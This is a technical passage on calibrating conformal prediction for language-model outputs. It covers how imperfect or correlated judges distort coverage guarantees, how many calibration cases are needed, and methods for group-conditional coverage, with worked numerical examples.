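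On FActScore, an entailment model with only 184 million parameters that compared each claim with the whole reference matched or outperformed the language models. On MATH, factuality was similar, but the language models kept more true claims and returned fewer empty responses. This is probably because a Wikipedia page may state a biographical fact directly, while a step in a solution usually has to be worked out.

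Chen and colleagues put the saving in computation at more than a factor of 100. Their estimates for a single pass are lower, at a factor of about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b, the language model they used for this comparison, and about 67 compared with Qwen3-8B. Averaging five ratings per claim, as they did in some experiments, would raise both figures above 100. Even the smaller saving matters in practice because the system has to score every claim in every response.

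## The judge that decides what counts as correct

Calibration uses only the judge's labels. If the judge accepts false statements, they count as successes, and the resulting threshold lets similar ones through. A 90 percent guarantee therefore means that the judge would accept 90 percent of outputs. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their proof works for any definition of entailment, whether experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker apply it.

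### From judged coverage to true coverage

Let J be the event that the judge accepts an output, and T the event that the output is really acceptable. Then

P(T) = P(J) − P(J and not T) + P(T and not J).

The last term cannot be negative, so

P(T) ≥ P(J) − P(J and not T).

True coverage is at least the judged coverage minus the probability that the judge accepts a wrong output.

Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of outputs, 5 percent of those are wrong, and 20 percent of the rejected ones are right. True coverage is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5 percent, and the bound gives 85.5 percent. If 15 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong, true coverage falls to 78.5 percent, although judged coverage is still 90 percent.

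If a developer knows that the judge wrongly accepts at most a fraction β of all outputs, they can compensate by calibrating with α − β instead of α. In the first case β is 4.5 percent, so 90 percent true coverage requires 94.5 percent judged coverage. But the new threshold changes which outputs the system returns, so the bound β must hold for those outputs too. If β is as large as α, the calibration can't allow any judged errors.

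The "output" in these formulas is a whole prediction set or a whole filtered response, so small error rates on single answers or claims can add up. A prediction set passes if the judge accepts any of its answers. If the judge independently accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.02, a set of ten wrong answers passes 18 percent of the time. Random judging errors therefore tend to make sampled sets less reliable than they appear. A filtered response passes only if the judge accepts every claim. If the judge independently rejects each true claim with probability 0.02, a response with ten true claims fails 18 percent of the time, so random errors tend to make claim filters stricter than they need to be.

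### What different judges get wrong

The judges in the earlier experiments range from string comparison to people with a search engine. These examples show typical mistakes.

| Judge | Wrong output it may accept | Correct output it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The name of a former minister, if the reference is out of date | "Samuel Clemens", if the reference lists only "Mark Twain" |
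| ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 | "The bank cut its interest rate to 5 percent" for "The bank raised its interest rate to 5 percent" (score 0.89) | "Borrowing has become more expensive" for the same reference (score 0) |
| Labeler for 14 medical conditions | A report that puts a finding in the wrong lung | A report that rules out a condition in wording the labeler misreads |
| Entailment model | "The drug cures migraine", from a text that says it helped some patients | "He died at 80", from a text that gives only the years of birth and death |
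| Language model | An invented book title attributed to a real author | A true claim that the reference text does not mention |
| Person | A plausible date that nobody looked up | A true but obscure claim that a quick search does not confirm |

All 14 labels from the medical labeler have to match, so small errors add up. If the labeler mislabeled each condition 1 percent of the time, independently, about 13 percent of equivalent reports would fail.

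Overlap scores also depend on length. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.29 and fails a cutoff of 0.35. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared such metrics with human judgments of 450 answers to factual questions, with four annotators for each answer. The metrics' agreement with the annotators changed sharply with the cutoff, and the best cutoff varied between datasets. At some cutoffs, a metric gave nearly every answer the same label and agreed with the annotators no better than chance. Earlier studies had used ROUGE cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.

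The prompted language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the annotators. The next best was a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the same order. It doesn't penalize long answers, but it accepts an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is correct. All these results are for short factual questions with a single reference answer, which is the easiest case for a judge.

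Longer texts are harder to judge, even for people. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies. The students agreed with each other on 73 percent of the claims, while GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5 percent and with the other on 77 percent. The difference is within sampling error, so the model agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other. That supports using the model in place of a single student, but not treating its labels as the truth. If the students erred independently and equally often, 73 percent agreement would mean that each mislabeled about 16 percent of the claims, which is a lot for a system that aims for a 5 percent error rate.

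Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness less than from the rule itself, under which "factual" means supported by the reference text. Chen and colleagues' instructions to the model include a worked example about Michael Scott, from the television series *The Office*. The example labels the claim "Michael Scott is the founder of The Michael Scott Paper Company" false because the reference text mentions only his other employer, although he does found that company in the series.

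Human labels also need checking, so Mohri and Hashimoto did the labeling themselves instead of relying on crowd workers. Their four categories (factual, subjective, unverifiable and false) at least let readers see how many labels depend on a convention rather than a fact.

### When the judge and the scorer make the same mistakes

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's, a faulty judge makes a scorer look worse than it is, but still allows a fair comparison of scorers. Santilli and colleagues prove this for AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a better confidence score than a random wrong one. If a fraction p of the accepted answers are really correct and a fraction q of the rejected ones are really wrong, their formula simplifies to

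measured AUROC = ½ + (p + q − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, as in the first example above, a scorer with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have an AUROC of 0.725. Every scorer's AUROC moves toward ½ by the same factor, so the ranking of the scorers does not change.

The judge's mistakes are more dangerous when the scorer shares them than when they are random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge accepts 20 of these. The system keeps the 500 answers with the highest scores, 25 of which are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are random, it misses about 5 of the 25, and the measured error rate is about 4 percent instead of 5. But if the wrong answers the judge accepts also tend to get high scores, all 20 may be among the 25, and the measured error rate would be only 1 percent.

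Calibration makes this worse because it lowers the threshold until the measured error rate reaches its target. With a 5 percent target and random mistakes by the judge, it stops at a true error rate of about 6.25 percent. If the judge's mistakes are equally frequent but shared, calibration might keep 600 answers, including 30 errors that the judge catches and the 20 it misses, for a true error rate of 8.3 percent.

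Length can cause this kind of overlap even when no language model acts as judge. Long answers have low sequence probabilities and also get low ROUGE-L scores when the reference is short. Santilli and colleagues found that using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive with established methods under overlap-based judges but ranked last under language-model judges. A probability-based scorer can therefore seem good at detecting errors when it is partly detecting long answers.

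Language-model judges reduce this problem, but they may share knowledge and tendencies with a scorer that is also a language model. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both scorer and judge. Using two different models may not remove this overlap. In the posterior sampling experiments, for example, GPT-4o scored the responses and GPT-5.4 labeled their claims, and both models come from OpenAI.

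### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard with four-option questions, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

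Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they got no credit for correctly answering questions the judge got wrong. A judge with a reliable reference answer is less prone to this mistake, but one that checks claims from memory can err in much the same way.

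A panel of judges seems an obvious solution, but its value depends on how independent the judges are. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

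All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have been expected to produce fewer than one such case. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of these, or 9 percent, so requiring unanimity would not support a 5 percent error target on this task. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of pairs and the best single model on 71.8 percent.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But he estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language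 models' errors correlate even with those of a different kind of automatic judge, and that using more expensive versions of the models did not remove the correlation.

### When label errors leave coverage intact

In ordinary classification, random label errors often make conformal prediction more cautious. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from a single annotator, who differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5 percent of images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90 to about 93 percent, and the prediction sets grew. The classifier usually assigns a mistaken label a low probability, so the label gets a high nonconformity score and raises the threshold.

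The effect reverses when mistakes favor labels to which the classifier assigns high probability. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues relabeled cases from the rarest class as the most common one, as might happen when doctors overlook a rare disease, and coverage fell below 90 percent. They also prove that any label noise reduces coverage for at least one score, so no general guarantee is possible. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can raise or lower coverage depending on how the scores are distributed.

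If the size of the noise is known, a stricter target can compensate for it, as in the earlier correction with β. Einbinder and colleagues measure the noise by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and noisy distributions assign to any event. If this distance is at most ε, lowering α by ε is enough. Their published formula adds the term instead of subtracting it, which would make the sets smaller. They caution that the distance is hard to estimate.

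Filters react to random errors much as the image classifier did. If 5 percent of the accepted claims are false and a random 5 percent of all labels are flipped, the measured error rate rises to 9.5 percent, because there are far more true claims to mislabel than false ones. Calibration responds by accepting fewer claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of models that describe images, flipped claim labels at random and then measured errors against the original labels:

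| Labels flipped | True error rate | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | Below 0.1% | 77.1% |

The error rate stayed within its limit, but at 15 percent noise the system declined more than three quarters of the prompts. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that accepts a language model's preference between two answers only when the model is confident enough. With 20 percent of the calibration labels flipped, many versions of the system accepted almost no judgments.

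These tests are reassuring about careless annotators, but they do not cover a judge that shares the scorer's mistakes, and their results do not apply to sets that need only one acceptable answer. If a model writes 20 wrong answers to a prompt and each label has a 5 percent chance of being flipped, at least one answer will be labeled acceptable 64 percent of the time. This noise hides the sampling floor, so calibration stops sampling too early.

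### Checking a cheap judge against people

A developer can have people check a sample of the outputs the judge accepts, since the damage depends on which wrong ones are among them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each pair of judge and model, because a judge may be more lenient toward some models than others.

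The sample should come from outputs that the system would return and the judge accepts. A sample of unfiltered responses could miss the mistakes that the judge and scorer share, which are concentrated among outputs the scorer rates highly. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find 10 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5 percent, but its 95 percent upper confidence limit is about 8.3 percent. With 90 percent judged coverage, true coverage is at least 0.90 × 0.917, or about 82.5 percent. This bound is valid even if the judge and scorer share many errors, provided the human checks are correct.

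An automated judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed, but only to a limited extent. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that adding more judges also requires trusted labels, because the developer needs them to learn how to combine the judges.

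### Intervals around a judge's ratings

Conformal prediction can also measure a judge's uncertainty. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the probabilities a language model gives to ratings from 1 to 5 to calculate an interval meant to contain the average human rating with 90 percent probability. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, use a simpler method that includes every rating within a fixed distance of the judge's rating, with the distance set by calibration.

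Both studies tested GPT-4o mini on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The results for Sheng and colleagues are from conformalized quantile regression, one of the nine methods they compared.

| Quality rated | Sheng and colleagues: width (at most 4), coverage | Gupta and Kumar: ratings in the set (at most 5), coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.09, 91% | 3.17, 93% |
| Coherence | 2.87, 93% | 4.51, 97% |
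| Consistency | 1.15, 94% | 4.76, 94% |
| Fluency | 1.44, 93% | 4.99, 99.5% |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that language models cannot reliably grade fluency. But the other method's intervals for fluency were among its narrowest, so Gupta and Kumar's choice of score probably explains much of the width of their sets. If people rate most summaries 5 and the judge rates them 3, the calibrated distance is 2, and a set centered on 3 covers the whole scale from 1 to 5. A method that learns this offset can return a narrow interval near 5. However, that interval may be narrow only because nearly all the summaries are fluent, in which case it is little evidence that the judge can recognize a bad one. The studies also used different prompts and sample sizes.

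Gupta and Kumar propose using the size of the prediction set to warn that a rating is unreliable. However, when the set contains every rating within a fixed distance of the judge's rating, its size can vary for a given judge and quality only because the scale has ends. If the distance is 2, a rating of 3 gets five possible values and a rating of 5 gets three, whatever the text. The correlation between size and error was 0.58 across all judges and qualities, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within each quality.

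Coverage was less dependable in Sheng and colleagues' tests on reasoning tasks, which had about 200 examples each. With GPT-4o mini as judge, one method covered only 69 to 79 percent of the human ratings on average over 30 random splits. The marginal guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, so small sets cannot explain this, and some step in the procedure probably violated the guarantee's assumptions. Quantile regression reached 90 percent on these tasks, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale with a range of 4.

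*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges and recalibrates the result on separate human ratings. Recalibration restores the coverage guarantee even if some of the original intervals are too narrow. However, the method gives more weight to judges that usually agree with the others. If most of the judges share a mistake, the one that doesn't gets less weight, and recalibration can compensate only by widening the interval for every text.

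An interval is also not enough to determine whether an output is acceptable. If the pass mark is 4 and the interval runs from 3 to 5, someone still has to decide. If it runs from 4 to 5, the output appears safe, but the 90 percent coverage is an average over all texts. If the judge gives a 5 to a persuasive false answer that an expert would rate 1, that answer can be among the 10 percent of misses, and its interval can be as narrow as a correct answer's.

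Calibrating these intervals requires human ratings. If those ratings are for outputs of the system the developer wants to certify, the developer could instead use them as labels to calibrate that system directly, without an automatic judge.

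## How much calibration data is needed, and of what kind

Expert labels are expensive, so developers want to calibrate with as few cases as possible. The minimum depends on α and the type of guarantee. The cases also have to come from the system the guarantee is meant to cover.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Split conformal prediction gives a finite threshold only if the number of calibration cases, n, is at least 1/α − 1. The minimum is therefore 9 cases for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

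Just above the minimum, one extra case can noticeably change coverage. With α = 0.05 and 38 cases, the threshold is the highest of the 38 scores and coverage is 38/39, or 97.4 percent. Adding a 39th case moves the threshold to the second-highest score and lowers coverage to exactly 95 percent. According to the general formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), coverage equals the 1−α target whenever (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number.

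### How far one calibration can miss its target

These minimums ensure only marginal coverage. The coverage of a single calibrated threshold varies according to the beta distribution introduced earlier.

Suppose the scores are independent and continuous. The coverage of a given threshold is the probability that a new score falls at or below it. Measured on this probability scale, the n calibration scores are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of these numbers, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and this has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. When (n+1)α is a whole number, Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as α(1−α)/(n+2). For α = 0.1, this works out as follows:

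| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 49 | 4.2 points | 12% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 499 | 1.3 points | Below 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | Below 0.1% |

Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many cases.

Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on only 25 responses at a time. At α = 0.2, the target is 80 percent correctness, but about 9 percent of calibration sets of that size would result in true correctness below 70 percent.

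Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, calibrated on 2,354 medical questions in one experiment and 7,246 biographies in another. With ordinary split conformal prediction and α = 0.1, sets of these sizes would reduce the standard deviation of coverage to 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points. But they could use so many cases only because language models labeled the claims. Adding cases reduces sampling error but not a judge's bias. If a judge wrongly accepts 3 percent of outputs, that error is as large as the standard deviation with 99 cases and three times the standard deviation with 999. Beyond a few hundred cases, better labels would probably help more than additional ones.

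### Certifying a single system

A calibration-conditional guarantee takes more data. Suppose the developer fixes one configuration in advance and tests it on n independent cases. If its true error rate were α, it would make no errors with probability (1−α)^n. An error-free test is therefore enough if

n ≥ log δ / log(1−α).

Certifying an error rate of at most α with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 29 calibration cases for α = 0.1, 59 for α = 0.05 and 299 for α = 0.01, if the system makes no errors on them. For α = 0.1, it takes 46 cases if the system makes one error and 61 if it makes two.

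A good system can still fail a test this small. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent gets through 29 cases without an error only 23 percent of the time. With 100 cases, the test for α = 0.1 allows four errors, and the same system passes 44 percent of the time. With 300 cases, it passes more than 90 percent of the time.

These numbers apply when each output is either right or wrong. For a loss that can take any value between 0 and 1, *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) includes Hoeffding's inequality as one option. It adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 150 cases even if the average loss is zero, although tighter bounds exist.

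### What counts as one case

For claim filtering, Cherian and colleagues define a case as a prompt, the model's response, the claims in that response and their labels. A thousand labeled claims from 50 biographies therefore count as 50 cases. Claims in one biography tend to be wrong together, for example when the model confuses two people with the same name.

Calibrating on individual claims would also give a different guarantee. If a cutoff removes each false claim independently with 90 percent probability, a response with five false claims ends up free of errors only 59 percent of the time.

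Each case must come from the same process as the outputs the system will produce. When a developer changes part of the system, some of the old material may still be useful:

| What changes | What the developer can keep | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Prompts, responses, claims, labels | Scores, threshold |
| Claim splitter | Prompts, responses | Claims, labels, scores, threshold |
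| Model or prompt template | Prompts, reference answers | Everything else |

A new scorer may use a different scale, so a cutoff of 0.74 can be strict for one scorer and lenient for another. A new claim splitter changes what the labels refer to. If it splits "born in Leeds in 1912" into two claims where the old one kept it whole, the old "false" label doesn't show whether the place or the year is wrong. A new model makes different mistakes, so a company that updates a hosted model without notice can invalidate its customers' calibration.

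### Several questions about one document

Suppose a company writes ten questions about each of five product manuals and calibrates with α = 0.1. In the extreme case where all ten questions about a manual get the same score, the 50 questions amount to only five calibration cases. The threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, which is the highest of the five distinct values. Coverage for a question about a new manual is then 5/6, or about 83 percent, instead of the intended 90 percent.

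Real questions about one manual are less alike than this, but they still share its difficult terms and missing pages. If the errors of questions about the same manual have a correlation of 0.3, then 10 questions from each of 100 manuals provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 270, independent questions, by the formula used earlier for panels of judges. The beta distribution for 1,000 cases would therefore understate how much coverage can vary. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses that distribution as a benchmark for independent cases and measures how far coverage departs from it in other settings.

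The usual experiment can hide this problem. If the company randomly splits its 50 questions into calibration and test halves, both contain questions about the same five manuals. Coverage in the test will look right, but it only applies to questions about those manuals.

The simplest remedy is to draw one question at random from each manual. This restores exchangeability if the manuals themselves are exchangeable, but it discards most of the labels. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, prove coverage for a rule that keeps all the scores when the data come in independent batches of equal size. With J calibration batches, their threshold simplifies to the quantile of the pooled scores at level

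(1−α)(J+1)/J.

If each manual is a batch, 100 manuals put the threshold at the 90.9th percentile, only slightly stricter than the threshold for 1,000 independent questions. With five manuals, the required percentile would be 108, so no finite threshold exists. The minimum applies to the number of manuals, however many questions the company writes about each.

### Choosing a score on separate data

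As noted earlier, a developer who uses the calibration cases to choose a score loses the coverage guarantee, because the choice favors those cases.

As an extreme example, suppose ten scorers each give every answer a random number between 0 and 1. The developer keeps the scorer with the lowest threshold, because it returns the smallest sets. That threshold is lowest only by chance, so with α = 0.05 and 19 calibration cases, coverage on new prompts falls from 95 to about 86 percent. Coverage is about 91 percent with 99 cases and about 94 percent with 999. Real scorers tend to agree more with each other, which usually makes the loss smaller, but the proof no longer limits how much coverage can fall.

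The standard solution is to choose the scorer on one part of the data and set the threshold on another. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 medical questions to learn how to combine four claim scores, then calibrated on separate questions. At α = 0.1, the learned combination retained an average of 39 percent of claims, compared with 24 percent for Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score.

Splitting the calibration data is a bigger problem when there is little of it. Using half of 100 cases to choose a scorer raises the standard deviation of coverage from about 3 to 4.2 percentage points at α = 0.1. A developer with so few labels may do better picking a scorer that worked well on a similar public dataset. Learn then Test also lets a developer choose from a fixed list of scorers without a split, but each one must pass a stricter test.

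### Labeling only some of the cases

A system in use receives many prompts that nobody has labeled. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, describe a method that decides for each new case whether to pay for a label. It tests each candidate threshold by betting that the threshold's error rate is below α. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each case multiplies the stake by

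1 + λ(α − LR/q).

Here λ is the size of the bet, q is the probability that the system requests a label for this case, L is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the output is an error and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q compensates for similar cases that went unlabeled. If the true error rate is at least α, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system can therefore adopt a threshold once the stakes for it and for all more cautious thresholds have reached 1/δ.

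With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the largest permitted bets, the stake reaches 20 after 29 labeled cases without an error, the same number as before. If the system labels a random fifth of its cases, it has to bet less, and the stake reaches 20 after 149 cases, about 30 of them labeled. Random labeling therefore doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in this example. To use fewer labels, the system has to request them where errors are more likely, or predict the errors. Xu and colleagues report that their labeling policies needed fewer labels than simpler strategies in simulations and on real data.

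The guarantee is still calibration-conditional and holds at every point during labeling, so a developer can stop labeling at any time. The cases must be independent and come from the same distribution, and the error rate must never rise as the threshold becomes more conservative.

### Adding labels from a model

Einbinder and colleagues have a model label many more cases, and use a small set of trusted labels to correct the error rate it finds. Their estimate is

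(model-labeled error rate on the unlabeled cases) + (true error rate − model-labeled error rate on the trusted cases).

Suppose a model flags errors in 6 percent of 10,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, people find errors in 9 percent and the model flags 5 percent. The corrected estimate is 6 + (9 − 5) = 10 percent. This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model is. The method also adds a margin for sampling error, which preserves the calibration-conditional guarantee when cases are independent.

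The number of human labels the method saves depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent. If they disagree on 4 percent of outputs, equally often in each direction, 200 human labels combined with the model's labels give an estimate about as precise as 430 human labels alone. If they disagree on 10 percent, the combined estimate is slightly less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. When a system makes few errors, the model's labels help only if they are very accurate. Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on image classification and on stopping a language model early when it classifies text, so its value for generated answers is still uncertain.

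### Synthetic cases

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses a large set of synthetic cases, such as generated images, alongside a small set of real ones. It takes the conformal threshold from the synthetic scores but keeps it between two of the real scores. For example, if the lower limit is the 12th smallest of 15 real scores, coverage is at least 12/16, or 75 percent, however poor the synthetic data are. Simply mixing the two sets would lose this guarantee.

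The guaranteed minimum coverage is marginal and can be lower than the user's target. Coverage is close to the target if real and synthetic scores have similar distributions. In experiments with images and tables, the method gave more informative prediction sets with as few as 15 real cases.

*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses synthetic labels only to learn how the threshold should vary between inputs, then uses a separate set of trusted cases to shift all the thresholds by the same amount. The full marginal guarantee holds even if the synthetic labels are arbitrarily wrong, as long as nobody uses the trusted set for anything else. The method still needs at least 1/α − 1 trusted cases.

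### Borrowing from related tasks

A company with thousands of labeled questions about older products may have only 16 about a new one. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses related tasks to learn how to predict a suitable threshold from a few examples, then uses further tasks to calibrate a correction to that prediction. On image classification, relation classification and chemical property prediction, this method gave smaller prediction sets than calibrating on the few examples alone.

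The guarantee holds only on average over tasks as well as cases. With a 90 percent target, coverage could be 95 percent on four tasks out of five and 70 percent on the fifth. The tasks also have to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if the company needs help with the new product because it is unlike the others.

### Calibrating without labels

Pang and colleagues need no labels to calibrate a filter that rejects unusual responses. They represent each response as a vector and measure how closely it aligns with other responses to the same question. Here, 90 percent coverage means that the filter accepts at least 90 percent of new responses, whether or not they are true. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer, that answer counts as typical.

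A second calibration step connects typicality with factual accuracy by comparing responses with reference answers. The resulting filter needs these references only for calibration. It is meant to keep responses that are more accurate than those it drops, or than the full batch, so the responses it keeps can still contain many errors.

The proof for this second step assumes that if a batch meets the target at one cutoff, it also meets it at every stricter one. This assumption can fail for the comparison between kept and dropped responses, because a stricter cutoff can remove accurate responses and shrink the difference. Pang and colleagues also added artificial outliers to their test responses, which are probably easier to detect than a model's ordinary mistakes.

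## Coverage for particular topics and levels of difficulty

Even with plenty of well-labeled calibration data, a 90 percent guarantee is an average over all prompts. Suppose 80 percent of the prompts a system receives are easy and get 95 percent coverage, while the other 20 percent are hard and get 70 percent. Overall coverage is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The system meets its average coverage guarantee exactly, but it fails on 30 percent of hard prompts, and these failures make up 60 percent of its total. This happens because it uses a single threshold, which is too strict for easy prompts and too lenient for hard ones. Average coverage would also fall if hard prompts became more common.

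Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the predictions for older patients are right often enough to compensate.

### Why no method can cover every prompt

Ideally, coverage would be 90 percent for each prompt. Barber and colleagues review earlier proofs that no method can guarantee this for all possible data unless its prediction intervals have infinite expected length almost everywhere. The proofs apply when the same input never occurs twice, which is nearly true of long prompts. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

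The calibration set contains no information about a prompt that isn't in it, unless we assume that similar prompts behave alike. Two worlds that differ only in the correct answer to one rare prompt would almost certainly produce the same calibration data, so the method would return the same prediction set in both. Any answer could be correct in some world, so to guarantee 90 percent coverage for that prompt, the set would have to include each possible answer with 90 percent probability. By the same argument, a claim filter would have to return an empty response to about 90 percent of rare prompts, because in some world all the claims are false.

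A weaker goal is 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least 10 percent of prompts, whatever defines the group. Ordinary conformal prediction can achieve this with a coverage target of 99.5 percent. The overall error rate is then at most 0.5 percent, so even if every error falls in one group with a 10 percent share, that group's error rate is at most 5 percent. But this target makes the sets very large and requires at least 199 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every group of that size, so a developer who wants much smaller sets has to name the specific groups to protect.

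### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, divides the calibration cases into groups and calculates a threshold for each group in the usual way. In the example above, the threshold becomes more conservative for hard prompts and less conservative for easy ones, so that both groups have 90 percent coverage. Feng and colleagues' filter for retrieved documents can use this method to set separate thresholds for medical topics.

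The system has to assign each new prompt to a group before the correct answer is available. This is easy for topics, but the system has to estimate difficulty from a proxy, such as the prompt's length or how much the model's sampled answers disagree.

Each group also needs enough calibration data of its own. If a topic accounts for 1 percent of prompts, a random calibration set of 1,000 contains about ten of them. With α = 0.1, the topic's threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage then averages 91 percent, but it falls below 80 percent in about one calibration in nine. The developer can collect extra cases from rare topics, because each threshold requires exchangeability only within its own group.

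Separate thresholds don't work directly when groups overlap. A question can be both about medicine and in Spanish, and the two groups may have different thresholds. Making a group for every combination soon leaves too little data in each one, since ten topics, three lengths and two languages already give 60 groups.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the single threshold with a function g(x) of the prompt's features. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. If a calibration case has score S, the regression charges

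- (1−α)(S − g(x)) if the score is at or above g(x),
- α(g(x) − S) if it is below.

With α = 0.1, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. If g has to be the same for every prompt, the total penalty is therefore smallest when about 10 percent of the scores are above g, which is the usual conformal threshold.

Now let g depend on two features:

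g(x) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if medical) + β₂ × (1 if Spanish).

Apart from scores that lie exactly on the fitted function, the best fit satisfies the following equation for every feature f:

Σᵢ f(xᵢ) × (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(xᵢ)} − (1−α)) = 0.

The term 1{Sᵢ ≤ g(xᵢ)} is 1 if the score is within its threshold and 0 otherwise. When f is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others, only medical prompts count in the sum, so a fraction 1−α of their scores must be within their thresholds. The same holds for Spanish prompts and, because of β₀, for all prompts together.

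The guarantee is exact because the sum includes the new case as well as the n calibration cases. If the new prompt is medical, it is exchangeable with the other medical cases and has the same chance as they do of scoring within its threshold. The new case's score is unknown, so the method tries possible values, refits the regression with each one and keeps those that do not exceed their own fitted threshold. Gibbs and colleagues prove that once a value exceeds its threshold, all higher values do too, so a quick search finds the largest value to keep.

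For every group G among the features, coverage then satisfies

1−α ≤ P(covered | G) ≤ 1−α + d/((n+1) P(G)),

where d is the number of features, including the constant. The upper limit requires continuous scores. With 999 calibration cases, three features and a 5 percent share of Spanish prompts, coverage for Spanish is between 90 and 96 percent. A randomized version achieves exactly 90 percent, but two runs on the same prompt can then give different results. Like ordinary split conformal prediction, both versions average over calibration sets.

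The method guarantees coverage only for the groups in the formula. In this example, coverage for medical questions in Spanish could be well below 90 percent if higher coverage for other medical questions and other Spanish questions offset it. To guarantee coverage for medical questions in Spanish, the developer would have to add that combination as a fourth feature.

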